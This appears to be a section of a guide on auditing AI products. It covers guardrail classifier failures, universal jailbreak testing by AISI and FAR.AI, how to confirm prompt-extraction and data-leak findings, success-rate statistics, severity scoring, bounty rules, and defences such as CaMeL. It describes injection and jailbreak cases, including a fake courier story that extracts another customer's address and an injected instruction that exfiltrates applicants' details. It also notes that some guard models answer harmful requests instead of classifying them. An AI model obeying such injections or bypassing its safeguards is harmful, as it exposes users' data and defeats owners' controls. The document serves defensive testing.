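Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice when an owner expects new attacks, because its accuracy fell least. It detected more of the new attacks than Qwen3Guard but refused 25.7% of harmless prompts. In the example of a million messages, it would refuse more than 250,000 harmless ones.

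Two of the models sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. An application may then let the request through because its developer planned only for "safe" or "unsafe" as output. Young considers this failure worse than an ordinary miss because the safety tool itself produces harmful text, but that is a less likely danger because the application has no reason to show the classifier's output to the user.

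### Why stacked layers fail together

Adding more filters appears to give an owner much less protection against new, unfamiliar prompts than against public ones. An owner could run Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B together and block any message that at least one of them flags. If the filters' errors were unrelated, about 0.3% of harmful public prompts would get past all three, compared with 18% to 25% of the new ones.

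Even those figures are probably optimistic, because some prompts are difficult for nearly every model. In Young's test, 291 prompts defeated at least seven of the ten models. About 139 would be expected if each model's misses had fallen at random among the harmful prompts. Most of the 291 were role-play jailbreaks or requests presented as research.

Layers can fail together because developers train them on many of the same public collections of attacks, or because the layers receive the same misleading text. If Victor claims that his bank email is for staff security training, the input classifier and the model both receive that claim. An output classifier that checks the reply alongside the request also receives it, and may approve the email because of it. Account monitoring is more likely to catch him because it can draw on the other thirty-nine emails.

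### Retrieved documents can change the verdict

In a feature with document search, the text around a request can affect a classifier even when nobody has tampered with that text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss models instructed to act as guardrails.

They collected 6,795 harmful requests and gave each one to the guardrails twice, once alone and once with five related passages from Wikipedia. The passages were harmless and the request was the same, so the verdict should have been the same as well. They measured how often it changed:

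flip rate = number of requests whose verdict changed / number of requests

They also set the models' randomness to zero, so the changes came from the added text.

| Use of the guardrail | Average flip rate | Range across models | Flips that made a correct verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking requests | 10.9% | 3–24% | 72% |
| Checking replies | 8.4% | 5–15% | 64% |

For replies, the guardrail judged the same reply with and without the Wikipedia passages. The last figure comes from 150 changed verdicts that the researchers labelled by hand. The worst result was for Llama Guard 4 when it checked requests. Adding the passages changed its verdict 24% of the time, and about 90% of those changes were from unsafe to safe, so it let through about 19 more of every 100 harmful requests.

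The passages changed about 14% of guardrail verdicts on 1,569 harmless requests that guardrails often refuse by mistake, but two-thirds of these changes corrected an error. Encyclopedia text seems to push verdicts towards "safe" whatever the request is, as if someone had raised the filter's threshold without telling the operator. A filter tested on bare messages may therefore miss more attacks in a product that adds documents to them.

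She et al. couldn't easily stop documents from flipping the guardrails' judgments. A single passage was enough to cause many of the flips, and random passages caused some. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer cut its flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for replies. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails it increased the proportion of request flips that were harmful.

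A developer can avoid the problem for requests by giving the input classifier only the customer's words, but the retrieved documents then need a separate check for injections. The choice of model also depends on whether it will check requests or replies. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five models on requests and the least stable on replies.

### How long it takes to find a general bypass

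Expert testers, unlike a benchmark, can change tactics after each refusal. They look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that does this work, describes such a jailbreak in *State of Jailbreaks* as "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information", in contrast to a single toxic remark.

When AISI published its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In tests of two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to bypass the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness, and over 7 hours to bypass the later system's, which required a new method.

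The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold improvement in safeguards "between model generations". The figure compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it is less general than that phrase suggests. AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were hardly any more resistant. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

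Several tests from 2026 cover newer models.

| Tester and system | General bypass found? | Effort | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Six hours | Answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 before launch | Yes, in every round | Some within hours | Help with long hacking tasks |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 | Yes, 448 | About $58 to find one | Compliance with over three-quarters of requests in a subject |
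| FAR.AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes, 249 | About $278 to find one | The same |
| FAR.AI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Over $14,200 without success | Nothing general |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the GPT-5.5 result and adds that the bypass also worked on multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* says the release has the company's strongest safeguards to date. OpenAI updated those safeguards after AISI's test, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This is probably the same test. The GPT-5.6 result comes from OpenAI's system card, as relayed by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI had reported, but AISI expected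 further testing to find similar ones.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). On Grok 4.5, the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks, while the expert-guided search found 385 with half as many attacks.

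The apparent disagreement between AISI and FAR.AI about GPT-5.6 arises because they tested different things. AISI's experts could invent and refine new methods, and OpenAI fixed what they found before launch. FAR.AI combined methods that were already public, which a careful developer should have defended against. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". Its $14,200 figure is therefore the cost of one kind of search that failed, and a skilled attacker with a new idea might spend less.

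FAR.AI's comparison is still useful to feature owners because it tested the models with the same attacks. A company that builds on a model with weak safeguards inherits those weaknesses. AISI's results are a reason not to rely completely on a model with strong safeguards either. Seven hours of expert work is also a smaller obstacle than it sounds, since the person who finds a method can publish it.

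The evidence on the newest models is less complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates jailbreaks separately for fixed prompts and multi-turn conversations. OpenAI released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A newer version can therefore be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces, which is a reason to repeat earlier tests after an upgrade.

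*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) reports tests that AISI ran with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Both models solved AISI's hardest simulated network attack. This result is evidence of what the models might do if someone bypassed their safeguards, but the tests didn't measure how hard those safeguards are to bypass.

### A failed refusal may not produce a harmful answer

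A model that stops refusing may still give a wrong, vague or useless answer. AISI warns that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice. The Star describes an unnamed system that eventually gave testers a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe for a lethal mixture. The recipe clearly shows that the refusal failed, but an expert would still have to judge whether the mixture would work and whether the answer adds anything to what a search engine would find.

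Some bypass methods also make the model's answers worse. A model that has to write in code or stay in character may make more mistakes, and in Nguyen and colleagues' tests of translated requests, non-refusals far outnumbered convincing answers. Testers can measure this loss by putting the same questions to a similar model without safeguards. AISI did this and found that its universal jailbreaks produced forbidden information almost as accurately as the model without safeguards. The bypasses of GPT-5.6 also appeared to preserve the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks. These results are more worrying than the number of successful jailbreaks because they suggest that attackers lose little of a model's ability when they bypass its safeguards.

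For many features, a reply can cause harm without being accurate. If a furniture shop's assistant insults a customer, the harm occurs when she reads the reply. If a health assistant breaks its rule against giving doses, a wrong dose is more dangerous than a correct one.

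## Confirming a finding and rating its severity

A model can invent a system prompt, a password or a customer's address, so before reporting a disclosure, a tester has to show that the text came from a real source. The November 2025 version of OpenAI's security bounty rules excludes cases where a model pretends to reveal secrets or run code. ChatGPT is meant to run Python inside a sandbox (an isolated environment), so the rules require anyone who claims to have escaped it to include the output of a command that prints the operating system's version. If the output shows a particular version from 2016, the tester is still inside the sandbox.

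### Markers and second accounts

A tester who can change the product's data should plant markers, random strings that each exist in only one place. The Nevan audit used one, the 16-character code in each model's system prompt. An audit of a whole product can use several. At the furniture shop, a tester might put one marker in the system prompt, another in an HR document and a third in a test customer's order notes. If the HR marker appears in a reply to a delivery driver, the tester knows that the text is real and came through the document search.

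A four-digit marker is too short, because a model that guesses a random four-digit number in each of 1,000 replies has about a 10% chance of producing it. The tester also has to keep the marker out of the attacking account's messages, because a model may repeat what it has just read. To catch leaks that are paraphrased or translated, the tester can also plant an unusual fact, such as an order for seven green footstools.

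Two test accounts can show whether data crosses the boundary between customers.

1. The tester creates accounts A and B and puts a marker in the notes for B's order.
2. From account A, in a new conversation, the tester tries to make the assistant reveal those notes.
3. Still from account A, the tester asks about an order number that doesn't exist.
4. The tester or the owner checks the server log for the documents and tool results that entered A's context window.

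The third step is a control, in which the tester asks about an order that doesn't exist. If the assistant supplies a name and address anyway, it invents records, and only the marker can show that B's notes are genuine. The tester can then use the log to find which step released them. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues kept a timestamped record of every exchange in the Nevan audit, and stored transcripts with checksums, short codes that change if someone edits a file.

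Outsiders usually can't plant a marker in a company's system prompt or read its logs, but they can extract the prompt several times, in separate conversations and using different methods, and compare the results. Invented prompts tend to vary in their details. Agreement isn't proof, though, because a model may produce the same invented stock phrases every time, especially if the developer has switched randomness off. It also helps to ask the same model the same questions without the company's prompt. If it gives much the same text, the extracted prompt is probably invented.

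Unusual details are better evidence. If the extracted text sets a refund limit of £85, and the assistant then approves a refund of £84 and refuses one of £86, the limit is almost certainly real. The rest of the text could still be partly invented.

### Stopping before real people's data

OpenAI tells researchers to use only their own accounts. If a flaw exposes someone else's data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy. Anthropic's security bounty policy of May 2026 bars researchers from exploiting a flaw further than needed to prove it and from downloading or keeping any data. Researchers who see such data by accident must say so in their report.

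With the two-account test, an auditor can follow these rules and still prove the flaw. In McHire, for example, two test applications would have been enough to show that one applicant could fetch another's record.

If a stranger's record appears, the tester can note the time, the request and the field names, but leave out the contents. An outside researcher who finds a leaked password should report it without trying it, since the owner can check in a minute whether it works. A commissioned tester may have permission to try it, if the contract covers the system the password opens.

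A researcher who stops at one record hasn't shown how many others were reachable, and an owner may use that to argue for a lower rating. But the owner can work out how many were reachable from the server's code and logs, without anyone copying the other records.

### Deciding whether a guardrail failed

No marker can show that a reply was harmful, so the tester needs to write down what counts as harmful before the first attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that, from a clean chat, got answers to all five of its biology questions without triggering moderation. Requiring a clean chat rules out help from earlier messages, and requiring all five answers rules out a prompt that works on only one question.

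A criterion for Cobalt's AI tutor would need to state the student's school year, the topic and the level of detail that counts as a failure. It would also help to include one example of a reply that fails and one that passes. Without a criterion, a tester who has spent a day on an attack may start counting slightly odd replies as failures.

People should judge at least some of the replies, and testers could copy the procedure in *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025). Two reviewers independently checked each of 72 research papers on LLMs and security for nine common mistakes, then discussed their differences. The team recorded both the first and the final decisions. In an audit, frequent disagreement between the reviewers' first decisions would suggest that the criterion is too vague.

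Large tests usually use a second model as the grader, and wrong labels from such graders are one of the nine mistakes on that list. Every paper had at least one of these mistakes, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the mistakes they contained.

The size of the problem depends on how rare success is. Suppose 40 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The grader labels 90% of the successes correctly but also labels 5% of the failures as successes.

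| | Real successes | Real failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Counted by the grader as successes | 36 | 48 | 84 |

If a grader detects 90% of successful attempts and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes, the report would give a success rate of 8.4% when the true rate is 4%. A model with a true rate of 1% would score about 5.9% with the same grader, so a fourfold difference between the two models would look like a factor of about 1.4. At high rates, missed successes matter more than false positives, and a true rate of 80% would appear as 73%.

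If *r* is the reported rate, *d* the share of real successes the grader recognises and *f* the share of failures it wrongly counts, then

true rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 4%. The correction depends on accurate estimates of *d* and *f*, which should come from replies in the same test that people have labelled. If the tester estimated *f* at 8%, the formula would give 0.5%, and at 2% it would give 7.3%.

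When successes are rare, having people check all 84 replies that the grader counted as successes is simpler. They would reject 48 and confirm 36, which establishes a success rate of at least 3.6% for this set of attempts. The four successes that the grader missed would still be among the other 916 replies, and a random sample of 100 of those would probably contain none of them.

### What a few attempts can establish

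Suppose an attack succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts. The observed rate is 15%, but luck has a large effect on a sample that small. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 20, the interval runs from about 5% to 36%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ), gives −1% to 31%, which includes impossible negative rates.

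Risk can also remain after a test with no successes. If the true success rate were 5.8%, 50 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so 50 failures in a row still allow a true rate of up to about 6%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success.

Both calculations, like the formula for repeated attempts, assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Each attempt should therefore start in a new conversation with the same settings, and ten prompts sent five times each don't count as 50 separate attempts. The tester should also choose the number of attempts in advance, since stopping as soon as an attack works tends to exaggerate its success rate. The result applies only to the attack tested, so 50 failures with one wording are very little evidence that another wording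 would fail.

The model has to stay the same too. Evertz and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks varied between snapshots of a model and between levels of compression. A provider can change the version behind a model name without announcing it, so a report should give the test date and, if the provider offers it, the exact version.

These intervals can determine whether a finding qualifies for a reward. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts prompt injections against a user's agent only if they work at least 50% of the time. Six successes in ten attempts give an interval of 31% to 83%, so the true rate could still be below 50%. With 20 attempts, a researcher needs at least 15 successes for the whole interval to be above 50%.

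The attack that worked 3 times in 20 would fail this test. It would still be dangerous, because an attacker who sent the victim ten emails would have about an 80% chance of at least one working, if the attempts were independent. The threshold makes reports easier for OpenAI to confirm, but an owner shouldn't use it to decide which flaws to fix.

### How the severity schemes work

A severity rating combines the harm a flaw could do with how easily someone could cause it. Testers usually consider the flaw's reach, the sensitivity of the data, the privileges an attacker needs, whether a user has to act, and how reliably the attack works. A flaw that lets any visitor read every customer's payment details on the first try is among the most severe disclosures. A flaw that lets an employee read one delivery note, in one attempt out of fifty and only after a colleague clicks a link, is much less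 serious.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard scale for rating the severity of software flaws and runs from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, an assessor records how difficult the attack is, which privileges it needs and whether another person has to act. The assessor then rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity (protection from unauthorised changes) and availability as none, low or high, for both the vulnerable system and others connected to it.

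OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), in version 0.8 from March 2026, starts with the CVSS score and raises it for features that can act on their own:

AIVSS = ( *B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T* ) × *M*

*B* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* depends on whether a working attack exists and is normally 0.97. *M* falls from 1 to 0.67 if the owner has strong, tested protections. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session. This flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7, its ten factors add up to 8, and its final score is 9.7.

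The method is less precise than its decimal scores make it look. OWASP itself tells assessors to compare severity bands (Low below 4, Medium from 4, High from 7 and Critical from 9) and not to average the scores of different findings.

Microsoft's severity table for AI systems rates findings in words, not numbers. The November 2024 version rates a prompt injection that takes another user's data as Critical if no user has to act and Important if someone has to click. SearchLeak would be Important. EchoLeak would be Critical if Microsoft's staff didn't count the employee's ordinary question as an action. For attacks that infer training data, the rating depends on how confidential the data is. Reconstructing a confidential record is Important, while learning that the record was in the training data is Moderate. These ratings apply only if the attacker can be confident enough of the result, which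 excludes lucky guesses. Microsoft's companion table defines the classes of data.

| | CVSS 4.0 | OWASP's AIVSS | Microsoft's AI table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Harm to the system and connected ones, with no count of people | The same, raised for features with powerful tools | Whether the attack affects another user |
| Data sensitivity | None, low or high loss of confidentiality | As in CVSS | Classes from public to highly confidential |
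| Privileges needed | Scored | Scored through CVSS | No separate criterion |
| User action | Scored | Scored through CVSS | Separates Critical from Important |
| Repeatability | No success rate | No success rate, but unpredictable behaviour raises the score | Part of "ease of exploitation" |

Repeatability fits badly into all three. An assessor using CVSS might record a 15% success rate as a special requirement of the attack or ignore it. In AIVSS, unpredictable behaviour raises the score even when it makes the attack less reliable.

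Google's AI bounty also works as a severity scheme, because the reward depends on the kind of attack and the product. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists eight categories, S1 and S2 followed by A1 to A6. S1, the most serious, covers attacks that change a victim's account or data. Flaws in flagship products such as Search and Gemini earn the most, up to $20,000 before bonuses. A researcher could therefore earn less for the same flaw in a minor product. This makes sense for Google's budget, but the reward doesn't measure the harm to the person whose data leaked.

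### Three findings under two schemes

The schemes rate even simple cases differently. Suppose an audit of the furniture shop's assistant produces three findings, each from an ordinary signed-in test account.

- **Harmless prompt.** The tester extracts the system prompt, which contains no secrets and no rule that the server doesn't also enforce.
- **One customer's record.** The assistant reveals a delivery address that the second test account typed into its own chat.
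- **Harmful content.** The assistant writes a convincing fake bank email in 18 of 20 attempts.

Suppose also that the assistant scores 4.5 on OWASP's ten factors. It gets 1 for issuing refunds without a person's approval, 1 for acting on ordinary language, and 0.5 for each of five other factors, such as having limited tools and remembering only the current session. The scores below use OWASP's default values for *T* and *M*.

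| Finding | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | 0.0 | 4.4 (Medium) | Not in scope |
| One customer's record | 5.3 | 7.4 (High) | Important, if the address counts as confidential |
| Harmful content | 0.0 or 5.3 | 4.4 or 7.4 | Content issue, assessed separately |

The harmless prompt scores zero in CVSS because nobody has lost anything. AIVSS still rates it Medium, because when *B* is zero the formula reduces to *F* × *T*, and the score comes entirely from what the assistant can do. OWASP anticipates large increases like this and advises owners to restrict the agent in response, but that advice makes little sense for a flaw with no effect. A sensible assessor would set the irrelevant factors to zero or leave the finding unscored.

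Microsoft's table has the opposite weakness. It excludes prompt extraction regardless of what the prompt contains, which is reasonable for this prompt but too broad for one containing a working database password. Microsoft's staff could presumably treat the password as a separate flaw.

Both schemes rate the exposure of the customer's record as more severe. Its CVSS score of 5.3 reflects a low loss of confidentiality. If the tester could obtain any customer's address at will, the loss would be high and the score would rise to 7.1. If the attack worked only occasionally and the assessor recorded that as a special requirement, the score would fall from 5.3 to 2.3. In Microsoft's table, the finding is Important if it is classified as an extraction of another user's input, but it could be Critical if it is classified as a prompt injection that took another user's data without any action by that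 user.

The scores are not useful for rating harmful content. One assessor could argue that the fake email didn't damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any system and give it zero. Another could call it a low loss of integrity, because the attacker made the assistant produce output its owner forbids, and give it 5.3, the same score as the leaked address. Neither score measures the harm to people who receive the email. Under either approach, a rude poem would score the same as advice that encouraged a child to stop eating.

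CVSS measures damage to systems, but the harm from content depends on who reads it, whether it is accurate, and whether the reader could easily have found it elsewhere. Microsoft instead assesses content under its responsible AI principles. That is better than assigning a misleading CVSS score, but an owner who sorts findings by security severity could overlook the content problems.

An audit report can rate content on its own scale. It should describe who could be harmed and how badly, whether the reply was usable, and how often the attack worked. For the fake emails, 18 successes in 20 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97% for the success rate. As in the Eurostar dispute, the report can also name a change that would raise the rating, such as letting the assistant send emails from the shop's own address.

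### What bounty programmes accept

The public bounty programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exclude ordinary jailbreaks. None of them has a simple rule for system prompts.

| Programme | Ordinary jailbreak | System prompt alone | Injection that takes another user's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security, November 2025 | Excluded | Probably excluded as model content | Needs a verifiable security impact |
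| OpenAI safety, March 2026 | Excluded | Not named | Accepted if it works at least half the time |
| Anthropic security, May 2026 | Excluded | Not named | Not named, and any report needs a working proof |
| Google AI, October 2025 | Excluded | Not named in the published summaries | Accepted as data exfiltration |

OpenAI's safety programme accepts model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning, as well as flaws that expose other proprietary information. A researcher could argue that a confidential system prompt qualifies, but OpenAI might disagree. Google's earlier programme had a clearer rule, accepting an extracted prompt only if it contained sensitive information (Google, 2023). Auditors should use a similar test when rating an extracted prompt.

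Reports seem to conflict on whether Google's current bug bounty programme covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that injections are out of scope, while TechRadar includes them among the vulnerabilities covered. The likely explanation is that Google pays for an injection only if it does something more serious than change a reply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists unauthorised actions and the exfiltration of sensitive data among the qualifying results.

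Companies have practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks from bug bounties. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session. It also says that duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify, which matters because only the first reporter gets paid. OpenAI says that safety problems in a model are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. These are good arguments about how to run a bounty, but they don't show that jailbreaks are harmless. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask researchers to report jailbreaks through other channels.

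Both companies also pay for the most serious jailbreaks in private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology test. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak in biology, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. These rewards address two weaknesses of the security scores by taking into account whether the content is usable and how widely the method works.

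The emphasis on universal methods suits findings about harmful content better than findings about data disclosure. *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (Axios, 2024) reported that Anthropic's earlier jailbreak bounty wouldn't cover a single, unrepeatable case of a model revealing credit card details. A model might well invent such details, but if they were real, one disclosure would be enough to harm the cardholder, and a tester should report it as a data exposure.

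Eligibility can also depend on whether a researcher reports a flaw alone or with others. Anthropic excludes reports of login cookies that scripts can read, one of the four weaknesses in the attack on Quarkslab's client. But it lets researchers combine several flaws in one report to demonstrate their impact, so the same weakness could matter as part of a working account takeover.

Anthropic makes participants in its private programme sign a confidentiality agreement, and they need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it. The agreement for OpenAI's private programme covers all prompts, replies and findings. These terms keep dangerous methods out of circulation, but other companies using the same model may never learn what the testers found.

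## Repairing findings and testing the repair

A finding usually comes with the exact prompt that produced it. The quickest response is to block that prompt, but this often leaves the flaw in place.

Suppose a tester signs in to the furniture shop's assistant as an ordinary customer, claims to be a courier with a torn label, and asks where order 4418 should go. The order belongs to another customer, but the assistant gives the address. The developer adds a filter that rejects messages about couriers and labels, resends the tester's prompt, gets a refusal, and marks the finding as fixed.

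An attacker can get around a filter that blocks known attack phrases by claiming to be the recipient's daughter, writing in Portuguese or spreading the request over two messages. David C warns against blocking such phrases because there are endless ways to reword them. The filter may also reject Maria's message when she writes that the courier tore the label off her parcel.

The tester's story got the model to request the order, but the address came from the order lookup, which accepts any order number. The developer should change the lookup so that it takes the customer's identity from the signed-in session and returns only that customer's orders. An attacker may still get the model to request order 4418, but the server will return nothing. This check works regardless of the attack's wording or language, and it also protects the mobile app if the app uses the same lookup. If the document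 store holds an old complaint that includes the address, the developer has to fix that exposure separately.

### Which repair fits which flaw

The order check blocks the attack whatever the model writes, unless the code has an error. The filter only makes the attack less likely to work.

| Flaw | Repair | Effect | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt or a tool description | Move it to the server and replace it | Blocks the path | The rest of the prompt can leak |
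| Access to another customer's record | Check ownership on the server | Blocks the path | An attacker steals a login, or staff accounts can open too much |
| Restricted documents in answers | Filter by permission before the search | Blocks the path | Someone has shared a file too widely, or the stored permissions are out of date |
| Scripts in replies | Encode the output so that the browser shows it as text | Blocks the path | The text can still be false or misleading |
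| Data sent out in image addresses | Allow only listed addresses | Blocks unlisted addresses | A listed service forwards the data, or a tool sends it |
| An agent with more power than its job needs | Remove tools and narrow their rights | Blocks the removed actions | An attacker misuses the remaining tools |
| Harmful actions that the agent's job does require | Ask a person to approve each one | Lowers the chance | The person approves without noticing the problem |
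| Forbidden content | Prompt wording, further training and classifiers | Lowers the chance | New wording gets through, and false alarms block customers |

Moving a password out of the prompt isn't enough by itself, because anyone who copied the old one can still use it.

A single finding may need both kinds of repair. Cobalt describes a fraud-detection system that gave testers snippets of personal data and the names of database tables. The fix limited the model to the data fields it needed and tightened the controls on its output. The limit on fields works no matter how an attacker words the request. The output controls have to recognise sensitive text in the remaining fields, so they are more likely to miss something.

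Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions is less reliable than it sounds. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Even an attentive user of an email assistant could miss data hidden in invisible characters, and checking a message through a voice assistant is harder still. An injected email could ask a colleague to ignore a security alert, so skipping approval for internal emails is risky even though the data would stay inside the company. Approval works best when it is limited to a few important actions and the user sees the exact recipient, amount and content.

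### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A parameterised query can fix an SQL injection finding but not a prompt injection one. David C therefore recommends spending less effort on keeping malicious text away from the model and more on limiting what the model can do after reading it. At worst, the attacker can use every tool the model has. David C suggests that an LLM may be the wrong choice for the job if the owner can't accept the risk that remains after limiting those tools.

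He also recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who reviews a lamp can't look up Maria's order, so the model shouldn't be able to while reading the review.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six agent designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

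| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading outside content | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the model misjudge the attacker's own document |
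| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads outside content, and another reads the content but has no tools | Change the text that the reading model produces |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the customer's message before the model writes up the results | Influence the first step, which still uses the message |

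Each design gives up some flexibility. An action selector will reject legitimate requests that its developer didn't anticipate. An agent that sets its plan in advance struggles with tasks in which the second step depends on what it finds in the first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe with current language models.

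"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" includes a case study of a furniture retailer's chatbot. One defence is a classifier that rejects messages on other topics, but it classifies each message as a whole, so a customer can hide an unrelated question behind one about sofas. A stricter version accepts only messages that closely resemble a request on an approved list. Context minimisation can protect the last step, when the model formats the answer. If a customer has pasted in a malicious prompt that asks for the answer as a link to an attacker's site, the system deletes the prompt before that step.

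The case study assumes that the chatbot's document search doesn't include product reviews, which makes an injection from that source unlikely. Maria's shop does include them, so it needs more protection. The dual LLM design would let one model summarise the reviews while a second, with access to her orders, handles the refund. The page should show the summary directly to Maria, because giving it to the second model could also pass on an injection.

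### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is the best-known working version of these ideas. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. Suppose Leila, the accountant, asks a CaMeL assistant to email her manager the total of this month's invoices.

1. A planning model receives Leila's request but none of her emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoices, extracts the amounts, adds them up and emails the total to her manager.
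2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second, quarantined model reads each invoice and returns the amount. It has no tools, and the planning model never reads its output.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the owner's security policies.

An invoice that contains instructions to forward Leila's mailbox can't add that step to the program, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong amount. The policies deal with attacks on the data. For example, if the program takes a recipient's address from an email, an attacker could supply their own address, and a policy could stop private data from going there.

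Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks and injection attacks for agents. Two injections succeeded, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains why. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow a document's payment instructions, a case CaMeL's designers don't claim to protect against. Separating instructions from data can't protect users from a document's author if they tell the agent to do whatever the document says. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, but the quotation contained the text that the benchmark counted as a successful attack. Neither injection took control of the agent against the user's wishes.

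*The LLMbda Calculus* also reruns CaMeL with and without its policies. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful. With them off, some injections succeeded. In two trials, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool each instruction named. This let the file's author choose the actions, even though the planning model never read the file.

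In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built and tested a multi-agent system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send the details to an outside email address as well.

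The database agent and the coordinator both handled the injected text as data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator then put the summary in its written request to the notification agent, which treats such requests as trusted instructions from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the injection and added the extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't read.

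They measured the effect with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | 0.0% |

The gap between agents looks minor at 0.2%, but an attacker who knows how a system passes messages can target it, as in the Slack example. Peters-Gill and colleagues also argue that protecting each agent separately can't secure a multi-agent system if any tool returns untrusted data, unless the agents' abilities are very limited.

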